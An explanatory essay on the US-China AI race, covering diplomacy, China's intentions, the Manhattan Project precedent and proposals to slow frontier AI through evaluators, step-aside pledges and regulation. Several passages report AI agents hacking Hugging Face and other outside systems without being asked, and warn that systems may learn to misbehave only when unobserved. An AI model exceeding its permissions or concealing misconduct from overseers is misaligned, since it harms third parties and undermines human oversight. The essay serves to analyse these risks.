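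ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the agreement. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls them the AI Dialogue. Trump dislikes the word AI and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, so the American name doesn't mean that the leaders agreed to discuss AI far more capable than any human.

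The Center for American Progress, a think tank, had called for such a channel before the visit. It argued that the two governments could talk seriously about losing control of AI without trusting each other, because each had selfish reasons to do so. The Chinese Communist Party's main aim is to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The party probably thinks such an AI is most likely to come from an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. If so, America's haste gives China a reason to talk, even though it also pushes China to race.

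Unofficial talks offer some support for this. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a long series of meetings on AI and national security. The meetings have continued through periods of tension, which Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes to mutual interest rather than mutual trust.

Chinese state television set two conditions for official talks in late August. The Americans would have to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition and show that any rules also applied to their own companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the second condition is already mostly met. The Trump administration took two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks, and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier companies from 2028. The first condition is harder to meet because the same chips can train both dangerous and profitable models.

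#### After the visit

The goodwill did not last long. By 2 October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

On 16 November, as Trump set off for China, his administration issued a rule requiring companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for American licences to receive advanced chips, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in foreign data centres, a gap that the House of Representatives had voted to close in January. It also loosened some controls by repealing a global licensing rule from the Biden years and exempting systems used by online retailers and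 social media companies.

Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" the next day (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). He said it went against the understandings the two sides had reached, and promised "necessary" measures in response.

Two days after that, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi proposed that the two countries coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that America opposed global regulation of AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement on minimum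 safety measures, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention such an agreement, the hotline, or the next round of the AI dialogue, which was due that month.

Trump also assured Xi that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). That assurance does little to reassure officials who have to plan for the two leaders' successors. Brockman and Sutskever had the same difficulty with Musk's assurance that he would later give up control of OpenAI.

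These three months only partly fit the security dilemma. China answered each new American restriction with a threat of its own, as the theory predicts. But the hotline came two weeks after Amodei's essay, and Xi repeated his offer to coordinate three days after the chip rule, so hostile words and export controls didn't end the talks, though they may have limited the results. America and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 but kept building missiles for decades. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warned that strategic competition could overshadow the AI dialogue unless both governments matched their policies to their stated goals.

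### Is China racing to superintelligence?

If China is not trying to build superintelligence, the United States would be racing to build it without a national rival, and might create one by racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gathers evidence that China's government has other priorities. The article is based on a paper about how technology companies use the idea of a race with China to get the policies they want. Its author wrote the paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and two others. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the supposed race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because people who believe in it may make it real.

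Almost everyone the article quotes promoting this idea works in American business or politics. This is partly because the article is about Silicon Valley, so the quotes don't show that Chinese leaders think differently. China's own plans are better evidence. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with a changing population, and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions AGI only to say that China will "explore development paths" towards it.

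The government's actions suggest the same, since it has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, which a serious national attempt at AGI would require. Its main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the world without letting one country dominate it. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, which they think will need a body that can act in the physical world.

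Private money is also scarcer in China. Zhipu AI, one of the country's best-known developers, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

However, China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. This ambition can't be a response to America's sweeping chip controls, which came five years later. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A government with a secret project would also leave it out of its published plans, although other countries could probably observe the data centres.

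The modest spending is hard to interpret. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it makes no sense for Chinese companies to bet everything on computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less money. That explains why China isn't racing now, but it also suggests that China might if it had more chips. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser under President Biden, drew this conclusion when he spoke to the Senate for Anthropic. Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor within America's control that could let China close the gap.

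China could also reach superintelligence without setting out to race for it. Castillo and Chan write that some Chinese models are, by some measures, as capable as American ones. If American companies are close to superintelligence, a Chinese company that only wants to keep up with them commercially will soon be close too.

Some American officials don't believe in a race to superintelligence either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that America would win when the world ran on American technology. He meant a contest for customers, which is close to what China's own plans describe.

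Public evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI and that several of its companies want AGI, but that its government has not begun a sprint to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that it would make an enormous effort once its leaders understood the stakes. So far the clearest sign that they are thinking about very powerful AI is Xi's repeated call to keep it under human control. Such a call is easy to make, but it suggests that he is not thinking only about winning.

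### The race argument in Washington

The idea that America must reach AGI before China came partly from people who worried about AI's dangers. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, traces the October 2022 chip controls to a small group of officials and advisers, including Chhabra and Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford. Several in the group had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Karnofsky co-founded. After the release of ChatGPT, senior officials increasingly accepted that AGI might come soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance.

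This resembles Karnofsky's story of the friend who learns that AI is powerful and decides his own side must have it, except that some of these people knew about the danger from the start. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, so the magazine had no obvious reason to exaggerate the grantmaker's role.

Once the argument for beating China was established, people used it to support opposite policies. Biden's officials used it to restrict chip sales, while David Sacks and the chipmaker Nvidia used it to argue for selling more chips, so that Chinese companies would depend on American technology and have less reason to develop their own. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, called it an open secret in Washington that people can get almost any policy through by linking it to China.

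Companies have often used the argument to oppose regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. SB 1047, a Californian bill from 2024, would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. Its opponents warned on a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The warning about China may have contributed, but the main objection he gave was that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how people used them.

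OpenAI has used the argument most widely. According to The New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official eventually concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies it says would help China gain the lead.

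In his 2025 essay "Mutually Assured Deregulation", the legal scholar Gilad Abiri describes a race in which each country drops its safeguards for fear that the other will get ahead, and both become less safe. He argues that leads in AI disappear too quickly to justify the lost safety.

There is some evidence of the same effect in China. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its Action Plan, which opens by declaring that America is in a race for "global dominance in AI". A Chinese participant remarked that this made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is only one remark, but it makes sense, because someone in Beijing who proposes limits on Chinese companies has to explain why the United States will not take advantage of them. Americans who propose cooperation face the same suspicion. When Senator Bernie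 Sanders held a panel on AI regulation with two Chinese scientists in 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

#### Would rules cost America its lead?

The race argument has not stopped regulation altogether. In 2026 the Trump administration, despite its talk of dominance, created what the Center for American Progress calls a secret licensing system for the most capable models. Illinois passed its audit law. Polls suggest that most voters would accept stricter rules even if they somewhat reduced America's lead. Officials can still regulate, especially after a frightening incident, but they first have to answer the objection about China.

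Whether the objection is sound depends on how much a rule would slow American companies and how far ahead they are. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that the gap is growing. If safety rules used up a tenth of America's computing power, an extraordinary amount, America would still have nine times as much as China.

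Delay could do more harm. If the best American models are six months ahead and a rule delays each release by three months, their lead among publicly available models would be halved. But a company could still use its model in its own research while it waits, so its technical lead might hardly shrink.

American companies have a fairer complaint about uneven rules. The federal licensing system exempts Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so an American model may face stricter controls in the United States than a Chinese one. This is a reason to apply the same rules to both, though, and the US government can do that without China's consent.

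### If the threat is real

Defenders of an American lead think this criticism mistakes warnings about China for the cause of the danger. China's government carried out the repression that Aschenbrenner describes for its own reasons, and it announced its aim to lead the world in AI without any prompting from Amodei. If such a government would use superintelligence to dominate others, Americans may make the danger worse by keeping quiet about it.

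Rivals can also exploit restraint. A country that pauses alone gives its rival time, and one that sells chips as a gesture of goodwill cannot easily get them back. Anthropic sees the main task as not squandering the advantage America already has, above all by no longer making it easier for China to catch up. Smuggling and distillation strengthen this argument because they show that Chinese companies will take opportunities that American policy leaves open. American companies would probably do the same, but that doesn't make it safer to leave those opportunities open.

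Critics can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a real threat can grow when the threatened side responds badly. Their best point is that promising lasting superiority adds nothing to America's security. Export controls work equally well whether or not anyone says they are meant to keep China behind for good. But politicians in a democracy have to justify expensive policies, and fear of China persuades more people than a technical argument about computing power. Appealing to that fear helps pass the policy but also alarms China.

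It is hard to tell from China's behaviour which side is right, because a frightened government and an ambitious one would both respond to tighter American controls by building more data centres and making more of their own chips. China's response to reassurance would be better evidence. Suppose America put its own frontier companies under strict public audits, as Chinese state television demanded, and offered China the same terms. If China accepted them, or relaxed its own efforts, fear was probably an important motive. If it raised new conditions each time America met the old ones, and used the delay to catch up, the defenders would have the better case.

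If China's government began to gather computing power for a national AGI project, historians would also want to know when it made the decision and what its officials said to each other. Evidence that they were reacting to American talk of dominance would support Ó hÉigeartaigh, while a plan that predated this talk would suggest that the race had been real all along.

A similar test applies to Americans. Someone who opposes safety rules because China is close behind should become more willing to accept them as the lead grows. If a company makes the same objection with a two-year lead as with a two-month lead, China is probably not its real reason.

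The incident channel could provide some early evidence of China's motives. America could begin by giving Chinese officials a full technical account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, as the Center for American Progress suggests. This would reveal little new, since the attack is already public. America could then see whether China reports a serious incident of its own. Silence wouldn't settle the question, because frightened governments hide their accidents too, but a candid report would be hard to explain if China cared only about winning.

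## The atomic bomb as a precedent

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The proposal was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report, according to MeriTalk. In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover" and that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies. A journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter objected that the commission wanted a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

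People who want America to build AGI first like the comparison because the Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb before any enemy had one. Critics also use the comparison, pointing out that Germany, the enemy the project's scientists feared most, was not building a bomb.

### A letter about uranium

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. But after German scientists split the uranium atom, he began to fear that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt after talking with Szilard and another physicist, Eugene Wigner.

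*Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939) was much more cautious than its reputation suggests. Einstein called powerful uranium bombs "conceivable" but "much less certain" than a chain reaction, and thought they might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. He asked for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, for a secure supply of uranium, and for help finding money for experiments. His evidence about Germany, given at the end, was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized and that scientists in Berlin were repeating some of the American research.

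Roosevelt received the letter in mid-October and set up a small advisory committee. He approved a serious atomic programme two years later, and the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942. It cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Einstein later called signing the letter the "one great mistake in my life", according to Letters of Note's *Einstein's one great mistake* (2009).

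### The programme Germany never started

By the time the Manhattan Project began, Germany had given up on a bomb. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, German researchers were ordered to drop work that would not produce results in time to affect the war. The army soon handed its uranium research back to a civilian council. In June 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, became convinced that trying to build a bomb was futile and backed the V-2 rocket instead.

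In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) use the costs of the Manhattan Project and the V-2 to estimate whether Germany could have built an atomic bomb if it had tried. They think it could not have built a uranium bomb, because the American plants that enriched uranium cost about three times as much as the whole V-2 programme, and similar plants in Germany would have been easy targets for bombers. A few plutonium bombs might have been ready by 1944, but only if Germany had started a large, well-organised project by about mid-1940.

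After defeating France in 1940, Germany saw no need for a new weapon. It also lacked a scientific basis for deciding to build one. In Britain, two refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, took only a few days in early 1940 to work out roughly how a uranium bomb would function. Nobody in Germany produced anything similar. Germany spent about 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, compared with 2 billion on the V-2. Historians still disagree about how hard the German physicists tried. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks they did what they could with the resources they had, while Popp and colleagues think they never tried to build a bomb.

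The Allied scientists knew little of this, and they had good reasons to worry. They knew that Germany had begun uranium research early and had quickly repaired a captured Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors need (HistoryNet). Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, tells the story as a warning to people who work on AI, but he accepts that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante". One of his readers defended them more strongly, arguing that if they had waited and been wrong, a murderous regime might have become the only government with nuclear weapons.

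The physicists didn't have to think a German bomb was likely to support building one. Suppose facing a German bomb without one of their own would have been 20 times as bad for the Allies as building a bomb they turned out not to need, and having one would have fully protected them. Then building it was worthwhile if the chance of a German bomb was above about 5%. Someone who blames the project for part of the later nuclear arms race might make the ratio 4 instead of 20, which raises the threshold to 20%. These numbers are invented, but in 1940 a sensible physicist could have thought the chance was above both thresholds.

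### When the evidence arrived

The same reasoning implies that the scientists should have reconsidered as a German bomb came to look less likely. Some reassuring evidence came early. In Britain, Peierls went through German physics journals from the first years of the war and found that many leading physicists were still publishing ordinary research, which suggested that Germany had no crash programme. In August 1942, he and his colleague Klaus Fuchs surveyed about six months of German papers and found little to alarm them.

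The Americans probably never studied these journals systematically, although doing so would have cost almost nothing compared with building a bomb. Such evidence was also easy to explain away. When a German paper seemed to show how far behind its authors were, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, warned in March 1944 that their ignorance might be feigned. He was right that a published paper could not rule out a secret project, but someone who treats every sign of weakness as a possible trick will struggle to discover that there is no race.

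Stronger evidence came from the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies through Europe to investigate German nuclear research. In November 1944 it found a large collection of scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

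Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. Four decades later, in *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that he already had doubts by March 1944, when General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat also reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long with all their resources, the Germans were unlikely to finish first. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, so he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

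Security officers had meanwhile compiled a file accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. He showed the file was worthless, but they still insisted that he not tell anyone why he was leaving. He had to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences.

In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Rotblat thought most of the others were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Those with more scruples usually told him they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

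The hope of ending the war was a serious new reason to continue, and it was consistent with the evidence about Germany. But it was a reason to use the bomb against a country that nobody thought was about to build one, whereas the original aim had been to deter Hitler. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon. By then the project was also so large and expensive that, in the view of Popp and colleagues, stopping it was out of the question.

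Some scientists may not have heard Goudsmit's conclusion. A committee at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote in June 1945 that its members had lived in "constant apprehension" about German progress until the war in Europe ended, six months after the discovery in Strasbourg. If the conclusion had not reached them, any blame for their failure to act on it before Germany surrendered in May belongs to the officials who kept it from them.

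### Who decided how to use it

That committee, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that fear of a German bomb had been the main reason American scientists started the work. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island before any attack on Japan. If Japan still refused to surrender, America could use the bomb if its allies and its own public approved. The committee feared that after a surprise attack, other countries would find it very hard to trust America when it proposed abolishing such weapons.

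Franck and his colleagues also argued that even if an agreement was hopeless, America should delay revealing the bomb and extend its lead, because revealing it would start an arms race by the next morning. They estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's head start. The Soviet Union, with a great deal of help from spies, tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

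The scientists finished their report too late. Ten days earlier, on 1 June, a government committee had concluded that America should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The scientists' report made project officials so angry that they blacked out some of its sentences in every copy.

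Szilard, who was on Franck's committee, also petitioned the president. His first version, *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President*, asked the president not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. Szilard then softened it to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, asked that America use the bomb only if it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The 70 signatories, including Szilard, argued that America's lead brought "the obligation of restraint".

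Mitchell writes in *The First Nuclear Protest* that by 4 July Groves had begun looking for ways to counter Szilard, whom the FBI was already following. Neither the president nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*. Somebody later drew up lists that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important". Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition from the original, thinks officials used these lists to retaliate against the signatories.

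The scientists who built the bomb disagreed about whether to use it, and a few had some influence. Oppenheimer sat on a scientific panel that recommended using it against Japan, according to the introduction to *Petition to the President of the United States* (1945). Politicians were therefore not alone in favoring its use. The scientists who wanted restraint had no way to make anyone listen.

The scientists who built the atomic bomb had little control over its use, and someone who wants trusted people to build AGI first faces the same difficulty. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb, but Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Harry Truman was president when America used it. The scientists had made no agreement with either man about when the country could use the bomb. Once they had built it, threatening to leave would hardly have helped. They had more power earlier, when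 the government needed their skills, but they spent those years trying to build a bomb before Hitler could.

### The missiles that weren't there

America again overestimated a rival in the late 1950s, when it believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in the missile race. Analysts at the research organisation RAND feared a surprise attack that would destroy most American bombers, according to Belfield. One of them, Daniel Ellsberg, worked 70-hour weeks and declined to join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect the money.

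When Ellsberg learned in 1961 how few missiles the Soviet Union had, he changed his view of its intentions as well as its strength. It could have built many more but had chosen not to, which was hard to reconcile with a plan for world conquest. But officials classified the new estimate above top secret, and the American build-up continued. Ellsberg later wrote that he and his colleagues had worked "obsessively, on a wrong problem".

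Two famous mistakes are too few to show that people usually overestimate their rivals. One of Belfield's readers complained that he had passed quickly over cases where people underestimated a rival, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build an atomic bomb. Belfield replied that he had meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to show which mistake is more common.

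One of his other examples should worry people on both sides of the argument. President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union assumed that America would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons, and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. As critics of racing would expect, fear of a race that did not exist led to a dangerous build-up. But America's decision to stop on its own did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop too.

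### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An atomic bomb can explode by accident or fall into the wrong hands, but it has no aims of its own and will not deceive its makers or resist being switched off. Rendall and colleagues therefore count losing control of AI as a danger that earlier arms races did not have. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, worldspiritsockpuppet compares AI developers to rival cities, each trying to pull a giant wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do. The horses may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. It is not any safer to have the biggest horse in your own square just because other cities are pulling in horses too.

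This difference weakens the case for racing to build AI. The scientists who feared Hitler could be fairly sure that an American bomb would do what Americans wanted. They briefly had to consider whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they could check that with physics they already understood, whereas nobody can do a similar calculation for a superintelligence.

AI also has commercial uses. The Manhattan Project had no customers, so Germany's defeat removed the main reason for it, even though the work continued. If China's government proved that it had no interest in AGI, American companies would still compete with one another and serve hundreds of millions of users. Good intelligence about a rival country would therefore do less to slow AI than it could have done to slow the bomb. Chinese companies are also building very capable AI to sell, so whatever the Chinese government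 intends, America has a real rival in AI, which it did not have when it built the bomb.

Private companies lead the development of AI, while the American government owned the bomb and controlled what its makers could say. Szilard's petition was secret and never reached the president, whereas AI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" in public. Staff at AI companies can also move to a rival or start their own company, and at OpenAI they helped bring Altman back. They have far more power than the scientists in Chicago had, though they can use it to speed AI up as well as slow it down.

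A new Manhattan Project could take much of that power away. The 2024 recommendation included multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, according to *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024). A military race would probably make the work secret, though such contracts would not have to. An employee who then learned that China was not racing might be allowed to leave but not to tell colleagues why, as Rotblat was.

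## Ways to hold the preference without feeding a race

The scientists who wanted the Allies to have an atomic bomb before Hitler did never agreed with their government on what should happen if Hitler turned out not to be building one. People who want a company or country they trust to lead in AI can still try to settle such questions in advance. A leader could use its lead to work on safety, a company could promise to step aside for a careful rival, or all the rivals could agree to slow down. People can also talk about AI in ways that make their listeners less keen to race.

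### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that wants to use its lead for safety has to notice when to slow down, accept what it loses by doing so, and be far enough ahead to finish the safety work before anyone overtakes it.

Noticing the danger may be the hardest part. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky worries that after AI systems cause some alarming incidents, developers will train them to behave better, the incidents will become rarer, and people will conclude that AI is safe. But the systems may just have learned to misbehave only when they won't be caught or can't be stopped. He compares this to Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean because he hid his doping so well. Executives can also ignore the warnings they get. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings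 months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Anthropic has given the clearest recent sign that a leading company will accept a delay for the sake of safety. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Amodei mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, with new shareholders watching.

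But the lead is short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Amodei thinks safety needs more time than that. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because studying that year's models to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. By his own figures, though, a company that stopped for a year to do this research would soon be protecting people only from its own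 models, because it would fall behind an American rival within months and probably behind a Chinese one by the end of the year.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks even two years would be too short. He writes for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

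If stricter export controls gave America the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for, American companies would have about as much time as Amodei wants, but they would still have to slow down together.

### Promising to step aside

A company that is behind can also make a race safer by leaving it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would be worked out case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

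When one of two close rivals joins the other, neither has to skip precautions for fear of losing, and the remaining project gains researchers and computing power. The promise to join could help even before anyone acts on it, because if a rival believes the promise, it has something to gain from being careful.

OpenAI is still competing with everyone, and whether anyone has met its charter's condition for stopping is arguable. AI progress has been so fast in 2026 that a reasonable person could give Anthropic a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. But the same person might give OpenAI an equal chance, and the charter covers only a project that comes close before OpenAI does. The next part of the charter commits OpenAI to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", and the better it keeps that commitment, the less often any rival will be clearly ahead.

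OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is close to AGI, careful enough, and committed to the right values. Because it was founded out of distrust of Google, it is unlikely to conclude that a rival deserves its help.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still stands. The clause was still on its website in June 2026, but that month OpenAI (2026) wrote in its public policy agenda that five core principles guide its work, and these reportedly leave out the promise. OpenAI had published the principles in April in *Our principles*, where it also said it would be open about "when, how, and why" its principles change. Employees and investors could therefore fairly ask whether the clause is still in force.

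OpenAI would have far more to lose by keeping the promise now than in 2018, when it was a nonprofit. In September 2026 it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. Those investors would be paying for a company that expects to win, or at least to keep competing.

A stronger version of the clause would let an outside panel decide when a rival had met the conditions, and would state in advance what help the company owed, such as a share of its computing power. Two companies could make the promise to each other, so that each knew the other would step aside if their positions were reversed. Even then, the company that stepped aside would need a way to check that the winner stayed careful once it had no competition.

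### Agreeing to slow down

If nobody has enough of a lead to slow down alone and nobody will step aside, the remaining option is for everyone to slow down together. In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for doing this now. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

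He does not want companies to stop training models. He wants them to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
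2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

The evaluators make the other steps more believable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace when a rival can speed up in secret, and outside evaluators who work on site are more likely to notice a speedup.

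Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI).

Karpf doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei gives as a precedent, have government power behind them. Anthropic also advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf expects that evaluators doing similar work alongside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. He thinks they will be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. OpenAI's rules for its evaluators cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would answer part of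 Karpf's objection, but not the part about pay.

#### The accord and the lawsuit

The companies took a small step towards common standards on 29 September, when executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team test whether the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

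The accord creates no legal duties, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, according to Basu.

Rivals that agree on a slower pace may also break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Six days after his essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They alleged that public support for slowing down from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Customers do lose something when companies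 deliberately delay better products, whatever the legal merits of the suit. A law that slowed every company down would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need to agree with each other.

#### The November proposals

On 30 November, Amodei outlined such a law. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve AI, and pace progress at the frontier more generally. According to the details Lifland quotes, governments could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release, and a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models.

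Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait on its own. Lotz reports that it has also paused some model launches, as well as delaying pretraining. One reader of StanislavKrym's post thought people were overlooking another sacrifice, which is that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and safety.

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still think building smarter AI is imperative, but they want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. AI companies would agree on the limits and would need adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

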